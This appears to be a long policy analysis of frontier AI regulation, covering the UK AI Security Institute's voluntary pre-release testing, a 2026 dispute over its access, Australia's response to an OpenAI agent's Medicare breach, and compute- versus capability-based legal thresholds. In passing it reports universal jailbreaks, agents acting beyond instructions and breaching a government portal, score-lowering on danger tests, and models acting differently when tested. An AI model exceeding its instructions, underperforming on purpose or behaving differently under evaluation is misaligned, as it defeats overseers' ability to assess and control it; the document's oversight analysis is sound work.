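The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the same texts, but the bills will need new numbers, new committee referrals and, after the election, some new supporters. The frontier AI laws of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

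## The United Kingdom: government testing without a statute

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) already tests leading models before their release, as American officials would under several bills in Congress. Developers take part by agreement, and no British law obliges them to cooperate. Ministers promised in 2024 to make this testing binding, but in December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea.

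### What the institute gets to see

The government created the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement to Parliament by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Bloomberg has described it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

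The UK government's access to AI models began with a political promise at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release. In 2025 the government signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither is legally binding. The detailed terms of the testing agreements do not appear to be public, so most of what outsiders know comes from accounts published after testing.

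In September 2025, OpenAI gave one of the fuller accounts of the institute's work, covering tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The testers were looking for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave them prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policies and versions of the models trained not to refuse requests. With those versions, the testers could measure the models' abilities separately from the strength of the safeguards. OpenAI also let them read the reasoning of the software that monitors conversations for danger. To demand similar access, the European Commission would have to open a formal evaluation and state its reasons.

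The institute tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks, help with chemical and biological weapons, or act on their own in ways people might not be able to control. It also tries to break their safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 pooled two years of results. Models could complete about half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Testers had also found a "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably gets a model to answer questions it is meant to refuse, for every system they had tried. But jailbreaks were getting harder to find. For biological misuse, finding one took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

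The 2026 results are more worrying. Stan reports that the institute's testers have caught AI agents taking actions nobody asked for. Two OpenAI tools broke the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (2026).

### When the testers find a problem

The institute reports its findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. OpenAI received more than a dozen reports of weaknesses from the 2025 tests and said that some led to engineering fixes. That is a good result for a voluntary scheme, and the fixes probably came sooner than a formal order would have.

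The institute got past the safeguards of every system it tried to jailbreak, and developers released those systems anyway. Safeguards that take seven hours of expert work to bypass may be strong enough to justify a release, but the company made that judgment without needing an official's agreement. The institute also does not certify models as safe.

Suppose Alder gives the institute access to Heron on 1 June, and on 20 June the testers report that it can break into well-defended networks. Alder can add safeguards, postpone the launch, limit it to security firms or go ahead on 1 July as planned. Even if Alder does go ahead, the government has ten days to warn hospitals and power companies, and it can also work on its own defences. According to Narayan's statement, officials in two pilot programmes used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments.

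The testers could try to pressure Alder by publishing what they found. But a body that needs companies to keep inviting it back has a reason to be careful about embarrassing them, and outsiders can't easily tell how much that affects what it publishes.

### Three weeks in September

The arrangement relied on goodwill, and its weakness became obvious in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. It was the first time the company had bypassed the testers (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The decision raised fears in Britain that frontier AI reviews would become "the sole province of Washington" (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

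On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until US authorities had examined them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a senior US official, who explained that "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The companies' agreements with US testers are voluntary too, but an American developer has more to fear from refusing the White House than from refusing the British government.

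On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models and was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to the statement, this access resulted from talks with the companies and the US government. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

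### The bill that did not arrive

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, said only that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation, and it listed no AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that legislation the following year would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute independent of ministers.

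No such bill appeared in 2025. The government first delayed it, then considered a broader bill that would also cover copyright. That December, more than 100 parliamentarians backed the campaign group ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, abolished the technology department, which would have been the natural sponsor of an AI bill. In September ministers admitted that parts of the department had not yet been assigned elsewhere, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026). Burnham has said that Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to put AI "centre stage" and work towards a global code.

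At Labour's party conference, Narayan gave a stranger reason for not legislating. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports the minister's claim that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes training a frontier model illegal. Narayan therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban on training. Even a ban would not cover most of the models that Britons use, because they are trained abroad. Getty Images dropped the training claim in its London lawsuit against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

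The government has sought one relevant power, through an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect services such as health, energy and drinking water. Ministers tabled the amendment on 19 October, and accounts of it differ a good deal. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. On Smith's reading, a developer could come under the bill as a "critical supplier" if an energy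 company or data centre used its model.

The two descriptions are compatible if the clause is broad and ministers intend to use it narrowly. Either way, coverage would depend on who uses a model, so a new model with no customers might fall outside the clause until after its release. The amendment is therefore a poor substitute for the 2024 promise.

### Calls for a legal duty, and the refusal

The pressure grew in the autumn. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that members of the House of Lords had asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. In the week before Reynolds's interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm, which could mean either a custom or a law. The Labour MP Liam Byrne argues that Parliament can set the terms for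 AI sold in Britain, and Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, wants a pause in training.

Reynolds answered on the BBC on 6 December that Britain might have "lost access to the frontier models" as a result of taking a legal step. Reynolds said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, that no single country could pass such a law on its own, and that having rules with no one to regulate would be as bad as having all the players and no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes Reynolds's view that it is "not as easy" as passing a law.

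EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) describes the alternative, in which existing regulators oversee AI in their own fields. The medicines regulator, for instance, can examine a diagnostic tool. This approach has the same gap as the EU's high-risk rules, because Heron doesn't belong to any one field.

### Would Britain lose access?

Reynolds's argument conflates British companies' and citizens' access to a model once it is on sale with the institute's access to test it beforehand. Officials fear a new regulator could put the institute's access at risk, according to the Guardian report that Constantin cites.

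Europe offers some evidence on the first point. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, compared releases in Britain and the EU with those in the United States. Smith quotes its finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The gap is small, though Smith treats the finding as proof that regulation does harm. Britain had delayed and withheld releases even though it has no frontier AI law. If the AI Act caused the whole difference, it accounted for 4 percentage points, but this is unlikely because the EU has other digital laws.

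I would not lean on those numbers too heavily in either direction, and neither should ministers.

In the percentages, a short delay counts the same as a refusal to launch. The Commission could not enforce its rules on models until August 2026, and Smith was quoting the study by October, so the study contains almost no evidence of how developers behave once fines are possible. The EU also has more than six times Britain's population, which gives a company more reason to accept its rules.

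Individual cases support both sides. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, made changes and restored access in about four weeks. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-reading models from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. This supports Reynolds, but Meta's complaint was mostly about using Europeans' data for training, not safety tests. Meta also launched its AI assistant in the EU in March 2025, after the AI Act had become law. China is a poor test because the leading American developers keep their services out of the country for political and security reasons as well.

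So developers do sometimes hold products back, usually temporarily and over data. Most of them already give the institute the access that a legal duty would require, so such a duty would be a weak reason to abandon a country of nearly 70 million people. Reynolds's remark about having no one to regulate is also hard to reconcile with the fact that Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

The case against a British law is stronger if the law would delay a launch. Suppose it required 30 days of testing before a model went on sale in Britain, and Alder gave the institute access only on 1 July, the day it launched Heron elsewhere. British security firms would have to wait until 31 July to use Heron, while criminals abroad could use it against British hospitals from 1 July. A law could avoid this by requiring access without delaying the launch, but it would then impose a duty to cooperate,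 not a release limit.

In September, however, the obstacle to the institute's early access was the White House. Britain lost that access without having passed any law, so declining to legislate does not secure it. But a law might have made the month worse. If Britain had banned the sale of untested models, Anthropic would have had to choose between honouring the White House's request and selling to British customers, who might have waited weeks for Opus 5.5. Supporters of a law can reply that the White House might have hesitated to make the request if it would cost American companies sales. Nobody knows which government would have given way, and this uncertainty is a stronger argument for Reynolds's caution than the idea that developers would leave.

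### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia faces a similar decision with a smaller market. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Breese links this and other attacks by AI agents on government bodies to the calls for legislation in Britain. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026).

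In September 2024 the government proposed stricter rules, in the form of ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, and suggested applying them to advanced general-purpose models too. One would have required developers to test models before release, and another would have required a conformity assessment. In December 2025 its National AI Plan dropped this approach in favour of existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute.

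It is unclear whether the crackdown now under discussion will bring back testing before release. A deadline for reporting incidents would address the three months of silence more directly. Under New York's 72-hour rule, the developer would have had to inform the state within days of learning of such an incident, if the breach met the law's definition. Testing might reveal that an agent tends to go beyond its instructions, as the British testers have found with others. But a test required just before public release could come too late for an agent that the developer is already using inside the company.

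## Training compute as the legal threshold

Any British or Australian law on frontier models would have to define which models it covers. Most of the laws and bills elsewhere use training compute. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in South Korea, California and the FRONTIER Act. Lawmakers are concerned about what a model can do, and compute is a proxy for that.

### Why lawmakers use it

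A developer knows how much compute a large training run will use before the run starts, because it first has to reserve thousands of chips for months. The EU can therefore require Alder to give notice of Heron in November, before training begins in January. A law could instead refer to dangerous abilities directly, but as Belfield points out, governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. By then, somebody may have misused or stolen the model.

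Training compute is also easy to estimate: an engineer can do it from the training plan with a few multiplications, while testing a model for dangerous abilities takes much more work. Compute reflects both the size of the model and the amount of training data. A threshold based on size alone would miss a small model trained on an enormous amount of text.

The third advantage is that a high threshold exempts small developers. A university group planning a run of 10^22 FLOP is a thousand times below the EU's threshold and can tell that without legal advice. Belfield argues that only a few companies can afford frontier runs, perhaps once or twice a year each, and that compliance would be a small fraction of their costs.

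All of this assumes that more compute keeps producing more capable models. In 2024, Belfield accepted that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly.

### Counting the operations

For a typical large language model, engineers use a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well over the EU's threshold and about a third of 10^26.

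The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this formula for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. They also allow a developer to estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Training the same model would take about 84 days on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed.

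The harder question is which operations to include. The general rule in the guidelines is to count whatever contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data (training examples written by a model) | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
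| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model whose answers this one learns from |
| Further training by the same developer after release | Experiments that only taught the staff something |

In the EU, if a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts toward the model's total. Developers need not count an abandoned run if its only use was what their engineers learned from it. South Korea's draft notice does not specify whether such runs count. The draft does include compute used for data preparation, so the same model could have different official totals in the EU and South Korea.

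Under the guidelines, a company that adapts another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which few companies could afford. In the South Korean example, a second company added 10^25 FLOP to a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25, or about a tenth of the original compute, so under the EU's rule the first developer would keep the duties. The one-third rule is clear and exempts most companies that adapt models, but it is a poor guide to danger because removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than training it did.

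The Commission also uses compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose, with an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, gives the draft figure as 10^22. The Commission explained that the smaller models behind the draft figure were research projects by universities and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover. It doesn't treat the new figure as conclusive, so a chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP, for example, is not a general-purpose model.

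Developers report all of these figures themselves. The guidelines let a developer choose its own method if, in its best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a run that took 1.1 × 10^25, although it would have to keep counting and notify the Commission once it knew the run had passed the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that no government in a survey of the EU, the United States and Britain had an independent technical way to check reported compute. The Commission can demand documents and infer compute from a run's cost, length or energy use. These checks would probably expose a tenfold error but could hardly settle a dispute over 20%.

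### How many models are above each threshold

Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI development, has identified 33 publicly known models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and 22 more that it could not rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the true number must now be higher. Two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. A separate Epoch AI summary lists the largest known run, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26.

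The number of models above the legal thresholds should grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Its 2027 estimate ranged from about 10 to 80, depending mainly on investment. For the EU's threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

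These compute figures are outsiders' estimates, since many developers no longer publish the details. In its main database, Epoch AI considers its most confident figures accurate to within a factor of three and its speculative ones to within a factor of 30. A model confidently estimated at 2 × 10^25 could have used 7 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell which companies have failed to notify the Commission.

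A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. The list includes GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has long since surpassed. It also includes video generators such as Sora, which have little to do with weapons or hacking.

### How well compute tracks capability

Among models of the same generation, compute tracks general ability fairly well, and Epoch AI's compute estimates are some evidence of this. When a developer kept its compute secret, Epoch AI often inferred it from the model's benchmark scores. For models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They would be useless if compute and ability were unrelated. But Epoch AI fitted the method only to models of similar efficiency, and did not trust it for models that reason at length before answering.

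Even within a generation, more training compute does not always produce a more capable model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that Llama 4 Behemoth, one of Meta's largest models, did not clearly outperform the best models from competing companies. Benchmarks of general ability are also an imperfect guide to danger. Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a small specialised model can be dangerous too, applies to any compute threshold.

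Comparisons across years are much less reliable, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 had in 2020 but scored far better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 guide by Anson Ho, calculates from this case that the compute needed for the same capability fell two- to fivefold a year.

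Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found a two- to sixfold fall each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold, with results for model families ranging from no fall to fiftyfold. Ho's own best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety non-profit MIRI, estimates the rate for developers catching up with a capability that someone else has already reached.

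Take a modest rate of threefold a year. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two, and would reach 10^25 about five weeks later. Other rates give very different periods:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for 10^26 FLOP to become 10^25 |
|---|---|
| Twofold | 3 years 4 months |
| Threefold | 2 years 1 month |
| Sixfold | 1 year 3 months |
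| Tenfold | 1 year |
| Sixtyfold | Under 7 months |

Even if training efficiency improves only threefold a year, Heron's 3 × 10^25 FLOP would produce about as much capability as 10^26 FLOP did 13 months earlier. A law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could therefore cover the first model with a dangerous ability but miss a model with the same ability a little over a year later.

There are good reasons to distrust the exact rates. Researchers have few data points because companies keep their compute secret, and developers can train models to do well on the benchmarks researchers use. Ho concedes that one criticism of an earlier estimate could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

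Most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). One was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, as Ho describes them, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern is general, small developers will catch up more slowly than the headline rates suggest, and a fixed threshold will stay useful for longer. However, the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the EU's threshold.

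These rates are easy to confuse with the falling price of using a model. Epoch AI has found that the price of getting a given level of performance from language models fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips and competition between suppliers can lower that price without any change in training, so a tenfold drop doesn't mean that the model could be trained with a tenth of the compute. The legal thresholds also don't count the computing that users pay for.

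### Distillation, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Some newer methods, such as distillation, weaken the link between compute and capability. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's answers. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The Commission's guidelines leave the larger model's training out of the small model's total, so the total understates the compute behind the small model's abilities. But including the larger model's training would put any minor model distilled from a frontier model over the threshold.

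Distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist in a larger model. A developer has to train that model first, and it will usually be over the compute threshold. A regulator could therefore learn of a new danger from the larger model even if it is never told about the smaller ones distilled from it.

Reinforcement learning may allow even frontier models to stay below a compute threshold. Language models used to get about a hundred times as much compute in the main training run as in the later stages. From late 2024, developers found that reinforcement learning could teach models to reason, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that this let them reach the same performance with a tenth of the compute in the main run. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it was better at coding and search. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If both are right,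 one of the most capable models of 2025 would have been below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in a law like California's.

California counts reinforcement learning towards the total. However, an operation spent on it can add much more capability than one spent on the main training run, and the law counts both the same. This problem may be partly temporary. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up the new methods, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still shows that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

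A model can also perform better after training if it uses more computing on each question, by reasoning through many intermediate steps or producing several answers and choosing the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that existing thresholds ignore this computing. Two customers can get quite different abilities from the same weights, depending on how much computing they pay for and which tools they connect, and a figure the developer calculates before training can't reflect that difference.

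### A first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this criticism. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommend letting governments replace the measure as well as update the number. The Commission describes compute as an imperfect proxy and may use benchmarks in future. Ansari is critical but considers compute a useful first screen. On this view, the threshold only has to identify models that need closer examination, and tests then show which are dangerous.

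When a compute threshold covers a harmless model, such as a large video generator, the developer loses some time and money on tests that show no serious risk. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious problem, because nobody is obliged to test a model below the threshold. The European Commission can address this by designating a smaller model, but California and South Korea have no such remedy.

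### Should the threshold rise or fall?

Belfield expected compute thresholds to rise over time so that they would cover only a few frontier systems. Ansari reports that one group of researchers has recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26, with periodic reviews. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues instead that a threshold has to fall once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute.

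The two sides want the threshold to serve different purposes. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models should rise with their training compute, which grows about fivefold a year by Epoch AI's figures. One meant to identify every model with a particular dangerous ability should fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve, for example by a factor of three each year. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the first threshold would be 2.5 × 10^27 after two years and the second 1.1 × 10^25. These differ by a factor of more than 200, so no compromise figure could serve both purposes for long.

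A compute threshold that rises over time suits dangers that nobody has identified yet, because new abilities tend to appear first in the largest models. It also keeps the number of covered models manageable for a regulator with a small staff. It works badly for known dangers, since a model that can help design a pathogen does not become safer when more capable models are released. Delaying the spread of an ability does help with some threats. If a hacking ability takes two years to reach smaller developers, hospitals have two years to fix their software, but it is much harder to prepare a vaccine for a pathogen that nobody has made yet.

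A falling threshold would cover many more companies, including the small ones that compute thresholds are supposed to spare. That is tolerable if the law requires little of them. A government could require a short notification for models above a low threshold that falls over time, and require audits and outside testing only for models above a high threshold that rises. The EU could move its threshold in either direction, but the FRONTIER Act would not allow a falling one.

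A threshold that rises automatically would avoid repeated political fights. Epoch AI classes a model as frontier if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released. Used as a legal test, this definition would always cover a few models. But before training Heron, Alder could not tell whether the test would cover it unless it knew how much compute its competitors were about to use. The law would therefore lose the early certainty that makes compute attractive as a threshold.

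A falling threshold eventually stops working too. *The Closing Window* warns that regulation based on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A single H100, a far more powerful data-centre chip, performs about 1.6 × 10^22 operations a year at half its peak speed, so it would need more than 600 years to reach 10^25. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, then after about six years one H100 could match that training run within a year. If it fell tenfold a year, this would happen in less than three years. Both estimates assume that the improvements help small training runs as much as large ones.

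## Capability as the legal threshold

Heron can break into well-defended networks, but a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not cover it. A law could avoid that result by referring to the ability itself, as product law often does with a hazard. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of American children's products, in which no part a child can reach may contain more than 100 parts per million of lead. Most of the trouble with capability thresholds arises because competent teams testing the same model for hacking ability may well disagree, whereas competent laboratories will measure about the same amount of lead in the same toy.

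Lawmakers could define a capability threshold as a score on named tests, a finding that a model can do a particular dangerous thing, or a position relative to the best models.

### A score on named tests

The preamble of the EU AI Act says that benchmarks should supplement the compute threshold, but the Act doesn't name any. In October 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published six studies by outside experts on how to classify models, which the Commission expects to inform its work under the Act (European Commission, 2025). One of the six, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), contains a complete scoring rule. Models that do well on one general benchmark tend to do well on others, so the proposal summarises much of a model's performance in a single number. It calculates this number with principal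 component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which models differ most.

The worked example uses more than 30 models and four public tests. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert over half an hour, MATH level 5 is the hardest part of a mathematics test, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. To score a model, a tester writes each result as a fraction, multiplies it by that test's weight, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25.

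| Test | Weight | Result of an invented model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 70% |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 50% |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 55% |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 90% |

The regulator picks a reference model, and that model's score becomes the threshold. If the reference is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the threshold is 0.99. The invented model's weighted results add up to 6.50, so it scores 1.25 and exceeds the threshold.

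The proposal starts with the tests that take the fewest resources, so that weaker models don't have to go through the full set. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing, and neither does one that scores below both 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% in mathematics. Only the remaining models would take the more resource-intensive tests, in which a model repairs software or does machine-learning work as an agent. The percentages are illustrative, and the regulator would choose the reference model.

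This rule suits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is about general ability, but it is much less suited to identifying dangerous models. A specialised model that designs proteins would fail MMLU-Pro at the first step, even if it could help someone build a weapon.

### A dangerous ability, or a place near the front

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) lists the definitions of frontier AI now in use. One covers models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". A threshold based on such capabilities fits the law's purpose better than any other, and it could cover Heron regardless of compute.

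A capability threshold needs more detailed wording before anyone can apply it. Suppose a statute covers any model that "can gain control of a well-defended network without human help". Heron succeeds on one practice network out of 20. The statute has to specify whether that counts, how many attempts testers may make, and what "well-defended" means once companies have improved their defences. It also has to list the dangers it covers. According to CSIS, all the US texts it compared cover cyberattacks, serious crimes with little human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The EU's rules add large-scale manipulation, for which a threshold would be far harder to define.

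A threshold set relative to other models avoids defining any particular ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad set of general benchmarks is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly requires a general-purpose model to outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities. The EU's definition allows no lag and requires a model to match or exceed the most advanced ones.

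The lag makes a relative threshold easier to predict. If Alder plans to launch Heron in July, the Forum's definition compares it with models that were on the market by the previous July, so Alder can look up their scores before it starts training. Under the EU's wording, the comparison depends on what competitors have released by the time someone applies the threshold.

Brundage and colleagues point out a drawback of any threshold tied to time. If progress slows, few new models will beat the best model from a year earlier, and the law will cover very few systems even though the newest are as dangerous as before. If progress speeds up, the law will cover almost every new model.

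### The EU's criteria and the American benchmark

A good threshold should be clear in advance, hard to game, up to date and open to challenge, but no design does well on all four.

| Threshold | Clear in advance | Hard to game | Up to date | Open to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on named tests | Yes | No, if the tests are public | Only with frequent revision | Yes, others can rerun the tests |
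| Dangerous ability | Only if the law defines it closely | Fairly, if outsiders choose the tasks | Mostly | Yes, if testers explain their methods |
| Relative position | Yes, if the law allows a time lag | No better than the tests behind it | Yes, automatically | Yes, if competitors' results are public |
| EU, Annex XIII | No | Fairly | Yes, if the Commission uses current tests | Yes |
| US classified cyber benchmark | No | Yes | Probably | Barely |

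Annex XIII, the EU's list of criteria for designating models, gives the Commission a lot of discretion. The criteria include benchmarks and autonomy, but the annex sets no pass marks and, apart from the presumption about business users, assigns no weights. This makes the designation process fairly hard to manipulate, because a developer that depresses one benchmark score still has to explain its data, its compute and its number of users. But Alder could not tell from the annex whether the Commission would designate a model like Heron if it had used less compute.

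The Commission could fix this by publishing detailed criteria, but it seems to have other priorities. According to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), an internal note listed the criteria for systemic risk among the work to set aside this year and prioritized a review of the compute threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to one. The formula remains a research proposal.

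The American cyber benchmark required by the June executive order is secret. Secrecy prevents developers from training models on the test tasks, and publishing a set of hacking tasks might help attackers. The government could keep the tasks secret and still publish the score at which a model is covered, but the order doesn't require this, and it creates no right that a developer could enforce in court. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the resulting framework covers as an unresolved question.

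The EU's criteria are a better basis for a legal duty than the American benchmark, because a developer can at least see what officials will look at and contest the result. The benchmark would be acceptable for choosing which models to examine, but it is a poor basis for restricting them.

### Why test results are unreliable triggers

Timing is the most obvious problem, because a test result comes too late for any duty that should apply during training. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of training data, which a developer can't go back and handle differently after learning that the law covers its model. Testing unfinished versions helps a little, but the final test is the most accurate. Axios reports that companies at the White House meetings in August were told to submit models as close to public release as possible. Officials would then have a realistic model to test but very little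 time to act on the results.

Results also depend on how hard testers work at elicitation, the evaluators' term for getting a model to show the best it can do. Heron may be useless at hacking in a plain chat window but dangerous once it has a command line, a code editor and permission to keep trying. Suppose it succeeds in 2% of attempts at a certain network. An honest tester who tries once will almost certainly report failure, while an equally honest one who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of seeing at least one success.

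A law can reduce the disagreement by prescribing the test method. Hobbhahn and colleagues specify the number of runs for each question-and-answer test and suggest giving models in the agent tests at least a command line, a Python tool and an editing tool. They only need to compare models under equal conditions, so they don't ask for the best possible setup. That is reasonable for ranking general ability, but it would be a mistake in a test for danger, because a serious attacker will use the best tools available, and a model that looks safe with basic tools may be dangerous with better ones.

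Developers could also game the tests, because a legal threshold gives them a reason to score low, whereas most benchmarks reward high scores. If the model with a score of 1.25 got 40% on GPQA-diamond instead of 50%, its score would drop to about 0.93 and the law would no longer cover it. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a ban on training models on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, with statistical checks and whistleblowers to detect it. If the regulator gets a much better result using the developer's stated method, the regulator's result should count. They also expect reputation to help, because customers see a low score as the sign of a poor product. This works for mathematics, but a low score for making pathogens won't put customers off, so developers can underperform on the tests that matter most for safety without losing customers.

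Some models also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested.

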